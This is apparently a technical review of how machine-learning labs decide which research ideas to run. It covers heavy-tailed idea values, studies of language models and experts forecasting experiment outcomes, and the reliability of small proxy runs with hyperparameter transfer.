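| Value kept | 9 units (15%) | 50 units (85%) |
| Average value of a rejected idea | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The cautious filter wrongly rejects only one idea, but that idea holds 85 per cent of the total value. The rejected ideas are therefore worth 0.55 units each on average, almost as much as the 0.59 average before screening. The laboratory probably wouldn't notice the mistake by testing a sample. If it tested 20 of the 91 rejected ideas, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of including the valuable one. Otherwise, all 20 would be worthless, and the laboratory would conclude that the filter works perfectly.

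In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer tested it, according to an article by Kohavi and Thomke quoted on the website GoodUI. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an alarm for results that looked too good to be true.

The cautious filter could still be useful if ideas are plentiful and experiments are scarce. Each experiment yields an average of 1 unit with the filter and 0.59 units without it, so the laboratory gains more from the same number of experiments even though it never finds a breakthrough. But if the unusual idea is worth more than 91 units, experiments on randomly chosen ideas yield more than 1 unit each on average. The harm the filter does therefore depends on the size of the rare successes, which a laboratory may not know until it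 has found one.

If small tests are unbiased, the laboratory can avoid the problem by testing every idea. If a full experiment measures an idea's value with a standard error of 0.5 units, a test with a hundredth of the data has a standard error of 5. Testing all 100 ideas this way would take as much data as one full experiment. The tests would be too noisy to distinguish the ideas worth 1 unit from zero, but the idea worth 50 would score about ten standard errors above zero.

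Azevedo and colleagues show that when the values of ideas have a heavy tail, small gains are probably luck, but very large ones are probably real and need little correction. This assumes that the experiment was sound. A bug or an under-tuned baseline can also produce a very large gain, so a laboratory should check such a result carefully before believing it.

### When ideas are modest and additive

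The ranking of the two filters reverses if the same 59 units are spread evenly over the ten good ideas, at 5.9 units each. The cautious filter misses one good idea and keeps 90 per cent of the value, while the bold filter misses nine and keeps 10 per cent. When good ideas are equally valuable and their gains add up, the loss depends only on how many the filter misses, so its average accuracy on good ideas is the right measure. If the gains overlap, missing one matters even less, because another idea may provide much of the same benefit.

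Work on a mature training program is probably closer to this case. The changes that Karpathy's agent found were mostly small, as were the later speedrun changes. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* likewise reports a rule of thumb that most ideas have little effect once a commercial product is well optimised. This rule isn't fully reliable, since a few changes produced most of Bing's gains even though it was a mature product.

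A laboratory looking for new architectures has more reason to worry about missing a rare success. It can limit the risk by running some of the ideas its filter rejects, and by judging the filter on how much of the ideas' total value it keeps, as well as how often it is right. Measuring the value kept requires test cases that include some very large successes, because a filter that always misses them can still score very well on ordinary ideas.

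## Can people or language models predict which ideas will work?

To screen ideas before running them, a laboratory needs a person or model that can predict their results. Language models now beat chance in several tests of this skill, while human experts have done no better than guessing in the few direct tests of theirs. But the models' scores are hard to interpret, because most of the tests are easier than a laboratory's real decisions and some take their answer keys from the kind of published comparison that re-tests have overturned.

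### Picking a winner and forecasting a score

In a pairwise test, the judge reads two ideas and predicts which will score higher, so guessing is right half the time. The test is easy to mark, but it counts a narrow win the same as a huge one, so a judge could do well and still miss the rare idea that holds most of the value. The test also doesn't show whether either idea is worth running, since both may be worse than the baseline.

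In a forecasting test, the judge predicts an idea's score or how much the idea will change the score. This tests whether the judge can predict both the direction and the size of the effect, but the exact score depends on details the judge may not know, such as how the data were split. Forecasts can also look accurate because most changes do very little, so *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' forecasts with two naive rules, one that always predicts the run's latest score and one that always predicts its best score so far. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Research Preference Models* that language models were unreliable at forecasting scores, so the judge inside their research agent compares pairs instead.

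Pairwise results also depend on how answers are marked. Language models often pick whichever idea comes first, so researchers ask about each pair twice, in both orders, and many count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Under this strict rule, guessing at random each time scores 25 per cent on average, and always picking the first idea scores zero. A model that gives the same answer in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs, and is correct on 50 of those 70, scores 50 per cent. This score could be mistaken for guessing, although 71 per cent of the model's consistent answers are right.

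### Models trained on published results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025; not the Wen who re-tested optimizers) used conference papers to build a test of predicting which of two ideas works better, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A language model extracted the ideas and their results from the papers, and the descriptions of the ideas omitted the results. Each pair consisted of two ideas compared in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as better. The dataset had 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, the cut-off date for GPT-4.1's training data. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 per cent.

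Their system searches for related papers from before the cut-off, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs then predicts the winner. In a test of untuned GPT-4.1 on 600 pairs, adding summaries of full papers raised the score from 42.0 per cent without retrieval to 53.0, while adding only abstracts lowered it to 38.8.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy (%) |
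|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned, with retrieval | 1,585 published pairs | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on outcomes | 1,585 published pairs | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on its own reasoning (two versions) | 1,585 published pairs | 48.0 and 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5, before and after fine-tuning | 1,585 published pairs | 45.0 and 53.7 |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 language-processing pairs | 64.4 |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 language-processing pairs | 48.9 |
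| Best expert on each topic | 45 language-processing pairs | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that untuned models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, do no better than random guessing. Their strict marking makes this conclusion too pessimistic, because a model that scores 52 per cent could have some real ability but answer inconsistently. Fine-tuning still produces a large gain. GPT-3.5 improved much less on the same pairs, which suggests that the data contain no simple shortcut that any model could learn.

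They also tested directly whether the system relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead it. It had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They then had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5 per cent where it did not. For 34 of the 289 features, accuracy on the second group fell below 62 per cent. The system tended to favour complex or specialised ideas, though it remained better than chance even when those ideas had lost.

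The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Language-processing experts had written about half of them and a language model the rest. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better method in 21 of them, or 63.6 per cent. Guessing at random would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. Its meaning also depends on how many of the new ideas succeeded, because if 21 of them had lost to their baselines, always choosing the baseline would have scored the same.

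*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that much smaller models can learn a similar task. The study used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks, with 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Under strict marking, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 20.1 per cent before training and 77.1 per cent after. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.0 to 56.5 per cent, and untuned GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. A version of Qwen3-8B that explains its choices reached 71.4 per cent with reinforcement learning.

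The trained model's accuracy fell from 77.1 to 45.7 per cent on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best trained version reached 49.1 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 61.1 to 46.0 per cent, so the new pairs were harder for both models. But the trained model lost about twice as many points, which suggests that much of what it had learned applies only to leaderboards like those in its training data.

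Mule and colleagues also tested their models on a version of Wen and colleagues' test set. Their best model scored 67.5 per cent, which they compare with 51.4 for untuned GPT-4.1. This small model did not match the best earlier system, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had scored 77.0 on the original version. But the small model had never trained on pairs from that source, so its score is good evidence that some of its skill carries over.

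### How well do people do?

Wen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned system with 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing. Of the researchers, 68 per cent had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each answer. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, while the system was right on 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, the researchers were right on 27.

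The system's lead over the best experts is therefore only two pairs, although choosing those experts after seeing the answers exaggerates their ability. With 45 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's accuracy is about 50 to 77 per cent. The experts had far less time than they would normally spend choosing a project, and no training on past pairs. The experiment is good evidence that quick expert judgement is unreliable, but weak evidence that models are better than experts who can study an idea properly.

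The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. An individual answer matched the majority vote 75.1 per cent of the time. Five people answering by coin flip would match their own majority about 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

Experts can also agree strongly and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, predicted the results of 50 tests with 48.5 per cent accuracy. Their majority vote was right on 24 tests, and even their most confident answers were right only 49.3 per cent of the time. The correlation ρ between practitioners' answers was 0.54. By the usual formula, n people are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the 15 practitioners were equivalent to only about 1.8. Asking more people adds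 little when they share the same mistaken beliefs. The study tested predictions about web pages rather than training methods, but it compared them with measured results.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested human judgement by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea for a new prompting method to carry out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas out of 10. After the experiments, 58 reviewers scored the resulting short papers on the same scale, without knowing the source of each idea.

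| Rating | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation between the two ratings, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The first reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.0 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower, at 4.1, although the difference from the human ideas was no longer statistically significant. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of an untested idea often assumed the method would work and overlooked missing baselines and high computing costs. They also considered whether changes made during the experiments had caused the drop. For six AI ideas, a planned study with human participants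 was dropped because it was too expensive, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

The correlations matter more for screening, because a laboratory must choose among individual ideas. Expected effectiveness hardly predicted measured effectiveness within either group. But with so few ideas, the data are still consistent with a true correlation as high as about 0.5. The later ratings are also opinions about a whole paper, including how well the idea was carried out, so they are a noisy measure of whether the method worked.

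### Forecasting results that nobody had published

Other researchers run every idea themselves instead of using published results. Many use MLE-bench, a set of past contests from the data-science website Kaggle, because its tasks are small and have fixed scoring rules.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 per cent. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8 per cent of the time. On a smaller set of pairs, adding a written report describing the data raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 56.7 per cent with the task and code alone to 61.3 per cent.

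Running both programs and choosing the one with the higher validation score identified the better program on the test data only 72.2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy of 61.5 per cent is therefore about halfway between guessing (50 per cent) and running the code, and its predictions take very little compute. Its advantage over guessing was still small with five programs, where it picked the best one 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

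Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used much newer models to test forecasts of how much a change would affect the result. They started from a middling solution to each of eight MLE-bench tasks. Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new versions, giving 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The model that proposed an idea also wrote the code and ran it once, with a limit of 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues analysed the 269 ideas left after removing failures.

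Five models then forecast the new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea and the exact code change. To combine tasks scored on different measures, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the real score changes on that task. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the predicted score changes as a function of the real ones. R² is the share of the variation that this line explains, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

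| Model | R² | Slope of the line | Correct direction (%) | Average real change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69 | 0.62σ |

All five slopes are below 1, so every model underestimated the large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 less than 0.5σ.

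This doesn't mean that a laboratory should adjust the forecasts upwards. Very large results are partly due to luck or unforeseeable details, so any sensible forecast will fall short of them. A laboratory sees the forecast first and needs to know what result to expect. The slope of the line that predicts real changes from forecasts is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so when it predicts an improvement of 1σ, the real improvement averages about 0.8σ. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large.

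Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tables of numbers to 0.02 on classifying leaves. With about 34 ideas per task, a few extreme results can change these figures a lot. On the task of predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, one idea added a column showing who gave the pizza, where known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. That column probably reveals the answer, so the higher score hardly reflects a better method.

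Bansal and colleagues also tested what affects the forecasts:

- **Reasoning.** Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It made little difference to the two weaker models.
- **Information.** The three strongest models did worse without the code change. A description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.
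- **Who writes the code.** When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 pairs of results were within 0.25σ of each other. A short description therefore usually determines the outcome, at least for changes this small.
- **Self-preference.** Models were not more optimistic about their own ideas. The average difference was 0.01σ, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ.

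The sample was unlike real research because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, so that there would be similar numbers of gains and losses. They also told the models to write plausible proposals without hinting at the expected result. Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88 per cent of the time for Fable 5.1, 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 52 per cent for Kimi K3. Ideas meant to worsen it still improved it 15, 15 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. A judge that knew only which instruction the writer had received would therefore correctly predict whether the score rose or fell about 74 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 beat that by about 8 points, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fell slightly short.

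The 82 per cent figure also can't be applied to a mature training program. If only 3 per cent of ideas work, a judge that rejects every idea is right 97 per cent of the time but useless. R² is more informative here, but it also depends on the mix of ideas. Removing the deliberate failures would probably lower R² by leaving less variation to explain.

A test closer to real research gave a less favourable result. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, forecast which would succeed and rank them. Another program then tried to run all 415 experiments. The forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average success rate for every experiment. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable one more often than a random pick was, but Kanke could not show that this ranking beat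 choosing the experiment the model had written first. Models also judged the value of the results, which adds some uncertainty.

### Leakage and easy pairs

A judge that has already read a result might appear to predict it. Wen and colleagues took the most care to prevent this, by using a cut-off date and testing on unpublished ideas. In the leaderboard study, Mule and colleagues deliberately gave the training and test ideas the same range of publication years, and most of the leaderboards supplied ideas for both sets. No idea appears in both sets, but a model could still learn which kinds of method tend to win on a particular benchmark. All the trained models except one favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One of them produced justifications that called an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

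The Kaggle tests have a different problem. The agents' programs were new, but the contests are years old, and many contestants described publicly what had worked for them. A model that correctly predicts that adding distances to airports will improve taxi fare forecasts may be remembering somebody's advice. That is still useful for an engineer, but it will not help much in judging whether a new idea will work.

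Researchers also tend to exclude close comparisons. Wen and colleagues removed ties, Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs, and Foster and colleagues removed pairs with very similar scores. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. This is reasonable, because noise can decide the winner of a close pair. But many useful changes to a mature program save less than 1 per cent of the training time, so a laboratory often has to choose between options that perform similarly. Bansal and colleagues kept the small changes, and found that excluding them improved every model's predictions of direction.

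### The problem with published labels

Both 77 per cent scores come from models trained and graded on published results, which include the unfair comparisons that re-tests have exposed. For instance, if a paper had compared LoRA-GA with plain LoRA only at a learning rate too low for plain LoRA, predicting a win for LoRA-GA would count as correct, even though its lead almost disappears with better tuning. The students who checked the labels for Wen and colleagues removed some openly unfair comparisons, but the 2.5 per cent error rate mostly measures how often a label disagrees with its paper, not how often the paper's winner would lose under equal tuning.

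False labels could change the results a great deal. Suppose that 20 of every 100 published winners would lose a fair re-test. A model that matches 77 of the 100 labels could be correct on as few as 57 pairs, if it agrees with all 20 false labels, or as many as 97, if it disagrees with all of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the false labels, it is correct on about 66. A model trained on such labels is more likely to be at the lower end, because it may have learned what researchers report as better instead of what is better. The human experts' score has the same problem, since some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

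The two published datasets probably contain different errors. Wen and colleagues compared ideas only when both came from the same paper, which keeps the conditions more similar, but the results come from researchers who usually wanted one of the two ideas to win. A leaderboard combines results from many papers, whose models may differ in size, training data and tuning, so a judge could do well by recognising which description implies a larger or newer model.

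Pairs of methods whose winner changed under equal tuning would provide a direct check. The judge would choose a winner from the original descriptions. If its choices mostly matched the original papers' results, it would have learned how papers tend to report results, and if they matched the re-tests, it would have learned something about the methods. The re-tests would have to be newer than the judge's training data, because a model trained on them could repeat their conclusions.

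## Can small, cheap experiments stand in for large ones?

A laboratory can test an idea on a small model first and pay for the full experiment only if the idea works there. The small run can cost a hundredth as much as the full one, or less. In the largest public test, which compared sets of training data, the set that did better on small models also did better on large ones in about 80 per cent of pairs. But poor tuning can reverse the order, and even a well-tuned small run can mislead if an idea's value depends on scale.

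### Why small runs are cheap

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, or 120N² if D is always 20 times N. A model with 1 billion parameters then needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations, and one with 100 million needs a hundredth as many. Lourie and colleagues point out that, by this rule, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

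Tuning can use up much of the compute that small experiments save, because small models are more sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues tried to measure how the loss falls as models grow. They saw no trend with 4 configurations per model size, a clear but imprecise trend with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Testing 100 ideas at 34 million parameters with 256 configurations each would take as much compute as 25 runs at 1 billion parameters. The same tests at 4 million parameters would take less than half the compute of one such run.

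### Carrying settings from one size to another

Laboratories have to do more tuning because the best settings usually change with model size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained a simple image classifier at several widths (the number of units in each layer). As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one.

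If a small screening run uses a learning rate taken from another setup, its result may reflect the learning rate rather than the idea being tested. If the rate is far too low for the small baseline, any change that makes the model learn faster will look like an improvement, as LoRA-GA did against under-tuned LoRA.

A small linear network shows why the best learning rate changes with width. Its output is f(x) = (v·u)x, where u and v each hold n weights, one per hidden unit. In the standard setup, the entries of u start with variance 1 and those of v with variance 1/n. One plain gradient step with learning rate 1 turns v into v + θu and u into u + θv, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(u·u)x, and u·u is about n because it sums n squares that average 1. The same step therefore changes the output about 100 times as much with 10,000 hidden units as with 100.

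Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve this in a Transformer. The layer that turns words into numbers changes by the same amount at any width, so it would barely learn at a rate low enough for the other layers. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, instead gives each kind of layer its own rule. For a network of width n trained with Adam, the rules are:

| Weights | Variance of starting values | Learning rate |
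|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first layer | Does not depend on n | Does not depend on n |
| Between hidden layers | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| From the last layer to the output | Proportional to 1/n², instead of the usual 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

In a Transformer, μP also divides the attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the number of entries in each of the vectors being compared. These scores control how much each token draws on the others. With these rules, one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. As the width grows, the curve of loss against learning rate settles into a fixed shape, and the best learning rate stays nearly the same. A researcher can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

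Yang and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by searching for good settings on a model with 40 million. The search took 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not account for the whole difference, because the baseline also used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different form of attention.

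A smaller test on translation was fairer because both methods got equal compute for tuning, enough to try 64 settings at a quarter of the width or 5 at full width. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score (higher is better) was 35.33 with settings tuned on the narrow model and 35.00 with settings tuned directly at full width. When settings were copied from the narrow model without μP, training failed.

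### Where transfer fails

μP does not cover settings that mainly limit memorisation, such as dropout and weight decay, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model. Later work suggests that weight decay is a large part of why learning rates transfer at all.

μP assumes that an update of a given relative size changes a layer's output more in a wide network than in a narrow one. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that this holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, the effect is about the same at every width, so the relative size of the updates should be the same too. With AdamW, that size settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. μP lowers η in wide networks, which makes the updates too small unless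 λ rises by the same factor. Learning rates transferred well to a 1-billion-parameter model only when the researchers kept ηλ constant. They conclude that μP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and that a stronger warmup can largely replace it.

The right rule for weight decay is still uncertain. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that weight decay makes the loss at larger sizes easier to predict but raises the final loss when the number of steps is fixed. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from weight decay in runs of a billion tokens.

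Settings tuned on short training runs also may not carry over to longer ones. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends μP to the dimensions in its title. The best learning rate carried over to more training data when the extra tokens came from larger batches, but not when they came from more steps at the same batch size. The paper also warns that transfer should get worse in very small models, so the smallest proxies may give the least reliable settings.

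Another approach is to tune at several sizes and fit a formula for the best learning rate. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two Transformer designs based on the open models Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. The formulas missed the best measured rate by 35 per cent on average for one design and 23 per cent for the other. In a much longer run, the rate the team selected was 3.6 times the prediction. Every rate the team tried in that run gave a loss within 1 per cent of the lowest, which is good enough for training a model but less reassuring for comparing ideas, because a 1 per cent difference in loss can correspond to about 20 per cent in compute.

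### Do small models choose the right data?

The most thorough ranking tests concern training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections that differed in sources and filtering. They used 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they counted one as better if its 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

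Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80 per cent of pairs, and training one such model takes only about 2 per cent of the compute used for the full-sized run. In some of the other 60 or so pairs, the two collections were nearly equal, so a wrong choice would do little harm. Chance also limits how accurate any proxy can be. For some collections, scores on most of the tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds, even at the largest size.

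The choice of measure also made a large difference. Very small models get most hard questions wrong, so the probability they assign to the correct answer is more informative than the number of questions they get right. With that measure, small models using 0.01 per cent of the full compute predicted the better collection more than 80 per cent of the time on several tests, including two of programming.

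Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a developer would tune the final model's settings to its data. When they trained a 125-million-parameter model, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of a popular web collection and a version of it with duplicates removed more strictly.

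They then compared 23 data recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one. When the small models used standard learning rates, the correlation between their ranking of the recipes and the larger models' ranking was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With much lower learning rates, it was above 0.92. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that about 78 and 88 per cent of pairs of recipes are in the right order.

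The reason lies in how one training step changes the validation loss:

Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the training loss and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how much a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The second term depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate η, so at ordinary rates it can reverse the ranking of two datasets. At a tiny rate, the second term is negligible and the first determines the ranking.

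This remedy probably won't work for optimizers. A new optimizer may help because it handles large steps better, and a tiny learning rate would hide that advantage.

### Architectures and optimizers

There is less evidence about changes to the model or the training method. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm with post-norm and found pre-norm better, a conclusion the field had taken nearly three years to reach. But this was a single question, and they already knew the accepted answer. Their search also used as much compute as about 4.6 training runs at 1 billion parameters, more than the two runs needed to train each design once at that size. The same search would use about 5 per cent of the compute for one run at 10 billion parameters, so such careful proxy studies save compute only when the final model is much larger. Karpathy's changes also carried over to a larger model, but that model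 was only twice as deep.

In the re-tests described earlier, optimizer rankings depended on training length, and some speedups shrank in larger models. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing a grid of model sizes and token-to-parameter ratios, because a short run can mislead even when the small model has the right design. Another review, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), lists as an open problem whether small experiments can reliably predict how optimizers rank at large scale.

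### Testing 100 ideas for the price of six

Successive halving is a standard way to spend a fixed amount of compute on many options. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies it to tuning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the total budget equally among the rounds. With n options, the number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up.
2. Share the first round's budget equally among all the options.
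3. Drop the worse half.
4. Share the next round's budget among the survivors, and repeat until one is left.

With 16 options and a budget of 64 units, each of the four rounds gets 16 units. All 16 options get 1 unit, then the best 8 get 2 more each, the best 4 get 4 more each, and the last 2 get 8 more each. The two finalists end up with 15 units each, and giving every option that many would have taken 240.

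In the original method, a surviving run continues from where it stopped. This is risky because rankings can change as the learning rate falls, as they did in the long runs by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. A laboratory can avoid this risk by training small models to completion in the early rounds and starting again with larger models in later rounds.

Screening ideas with small experiments first can save a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, each with 1 per cent of the compute of a full run, for example by using models a tenth of the size. Together, these small runs use as much compute as one full run. If the laboratory then runs the best five ideas in full, it uses the compute of six full runs instead of 100.

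The laboratory will sometimes drop the best idea. If the ideas' values and the proxy's errors are both normally distributed, a proxy that orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly will place the best of 100 ideas in its top five a little over 70 per cent of the time. The chance rises to about 95 per cent if the proxy orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly. It falls to about 18 per cent if the proxy orders 60 per cent correctly, which is still better than the 5 per cent chance from picking five ideas at random.

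Screening can be worthwhile even when it makes mistakes. If three of the 100 ideas work and screening ranks two of them in the top five, a laboratory that tests only those five does 2.5 full runs per success, compared with about 33 if it tests everything. It misses the third idea, which could be the most valuable, and the test by Wang, Wu and colleagues shows that such a miss can matter a lot. When they ran only the few recipes that a proxy with a standard learning rate ranked highest, the best of those could have a validation loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall.

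### Ideas whose value changes with scale

Running more seeds reduces random errors in how small experiments rank ideas, but it can't correct a bias against ideas that work best in large models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a small enough test would have understated it. Small tests also overstate the value of tricks that help only small models.

Suppose idea A has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 at 1 per cent of the full budget, but a gain of only 1 at the full budget, which is no improvement over the baseline. Idea B has a gain of 0.9 in the small test, so it is worse than the baseline there, but its gain grows by 26 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 0.9 × 1.26², or 1.43, at the full budget. A laboratory that tests both ideas at 1 per cent will keep A and reject B.

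Researchers usually respond by testing each idea at several sizes and extending the trend. At 0.1 per cent of the full budget, B's gain would be only 0.71, so two proxy runs would show B catching up. The second run needs only a tenth as much compute as the first.

In practice, a reliable trend takes more compute than that. *ArchSpace*, a public platform, tests new architectures this way at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations. It offers three levels of tuning. The compute totals below follow from those budgets, and the last column compares them with the platform's final check, which trains a 1-billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens.

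| Tuning for the new design | Training runs | Calculations | Cost relative to the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: reuse the baseline's best settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1 |
| Search 4 to 6 model sizes per budget | 20 to 30 | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Also try 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each size | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² | 6 to 9 |

The level that uses the least compute compares a baseline with tuned settings to a new design with borrowed ones. This is the same fault that re-tests have exposed, except that here it favors the baseline. The platform's developers consider this acceptable when the two designs are similar. The level that uses the most compute is fair, but it makes sense only if the final model will be much larger than the one in the platform's own check.

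With the most compute-intensive level of tuning, the fitted trends predicted the loss of four larger models to within 0.5 per cent, at up to about ten times the largest budget used for fitting. The predictions were 0.2 and 0.3 per cent too high for Qwen3.5 and 0.3 and 0.5 per cent too low for OLMo3. Errors in opposite directions add up when someone uses the trends to compare two designs. The platform's developers have so far published only these baselines, so nobody yet knows how well the method can be used to identify the best new proposals.

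Other tests of trend-fitting are less encouraging. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting trends across model sizes, and none chose data better than ranking the options at one size with the same compute. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same trend several times to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using a different sample of 128 runs per size each time. The fitted curves were similar near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each implied a different minimum loss for very large models.

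Researchers can make the curves more stable by adding assumptions. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes that all optimizers share the same exponents, which set how fast the loss falls with model size and data, and differ only by constant factors. But this rules out an advantage that steadily grows or shrinks with scale, which is the effect a laboratory would be looking for. The assumption may also be false, since Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent depends on the optimizer in a simplified mathematical model of a network. They leave open whether this holds for large language models.

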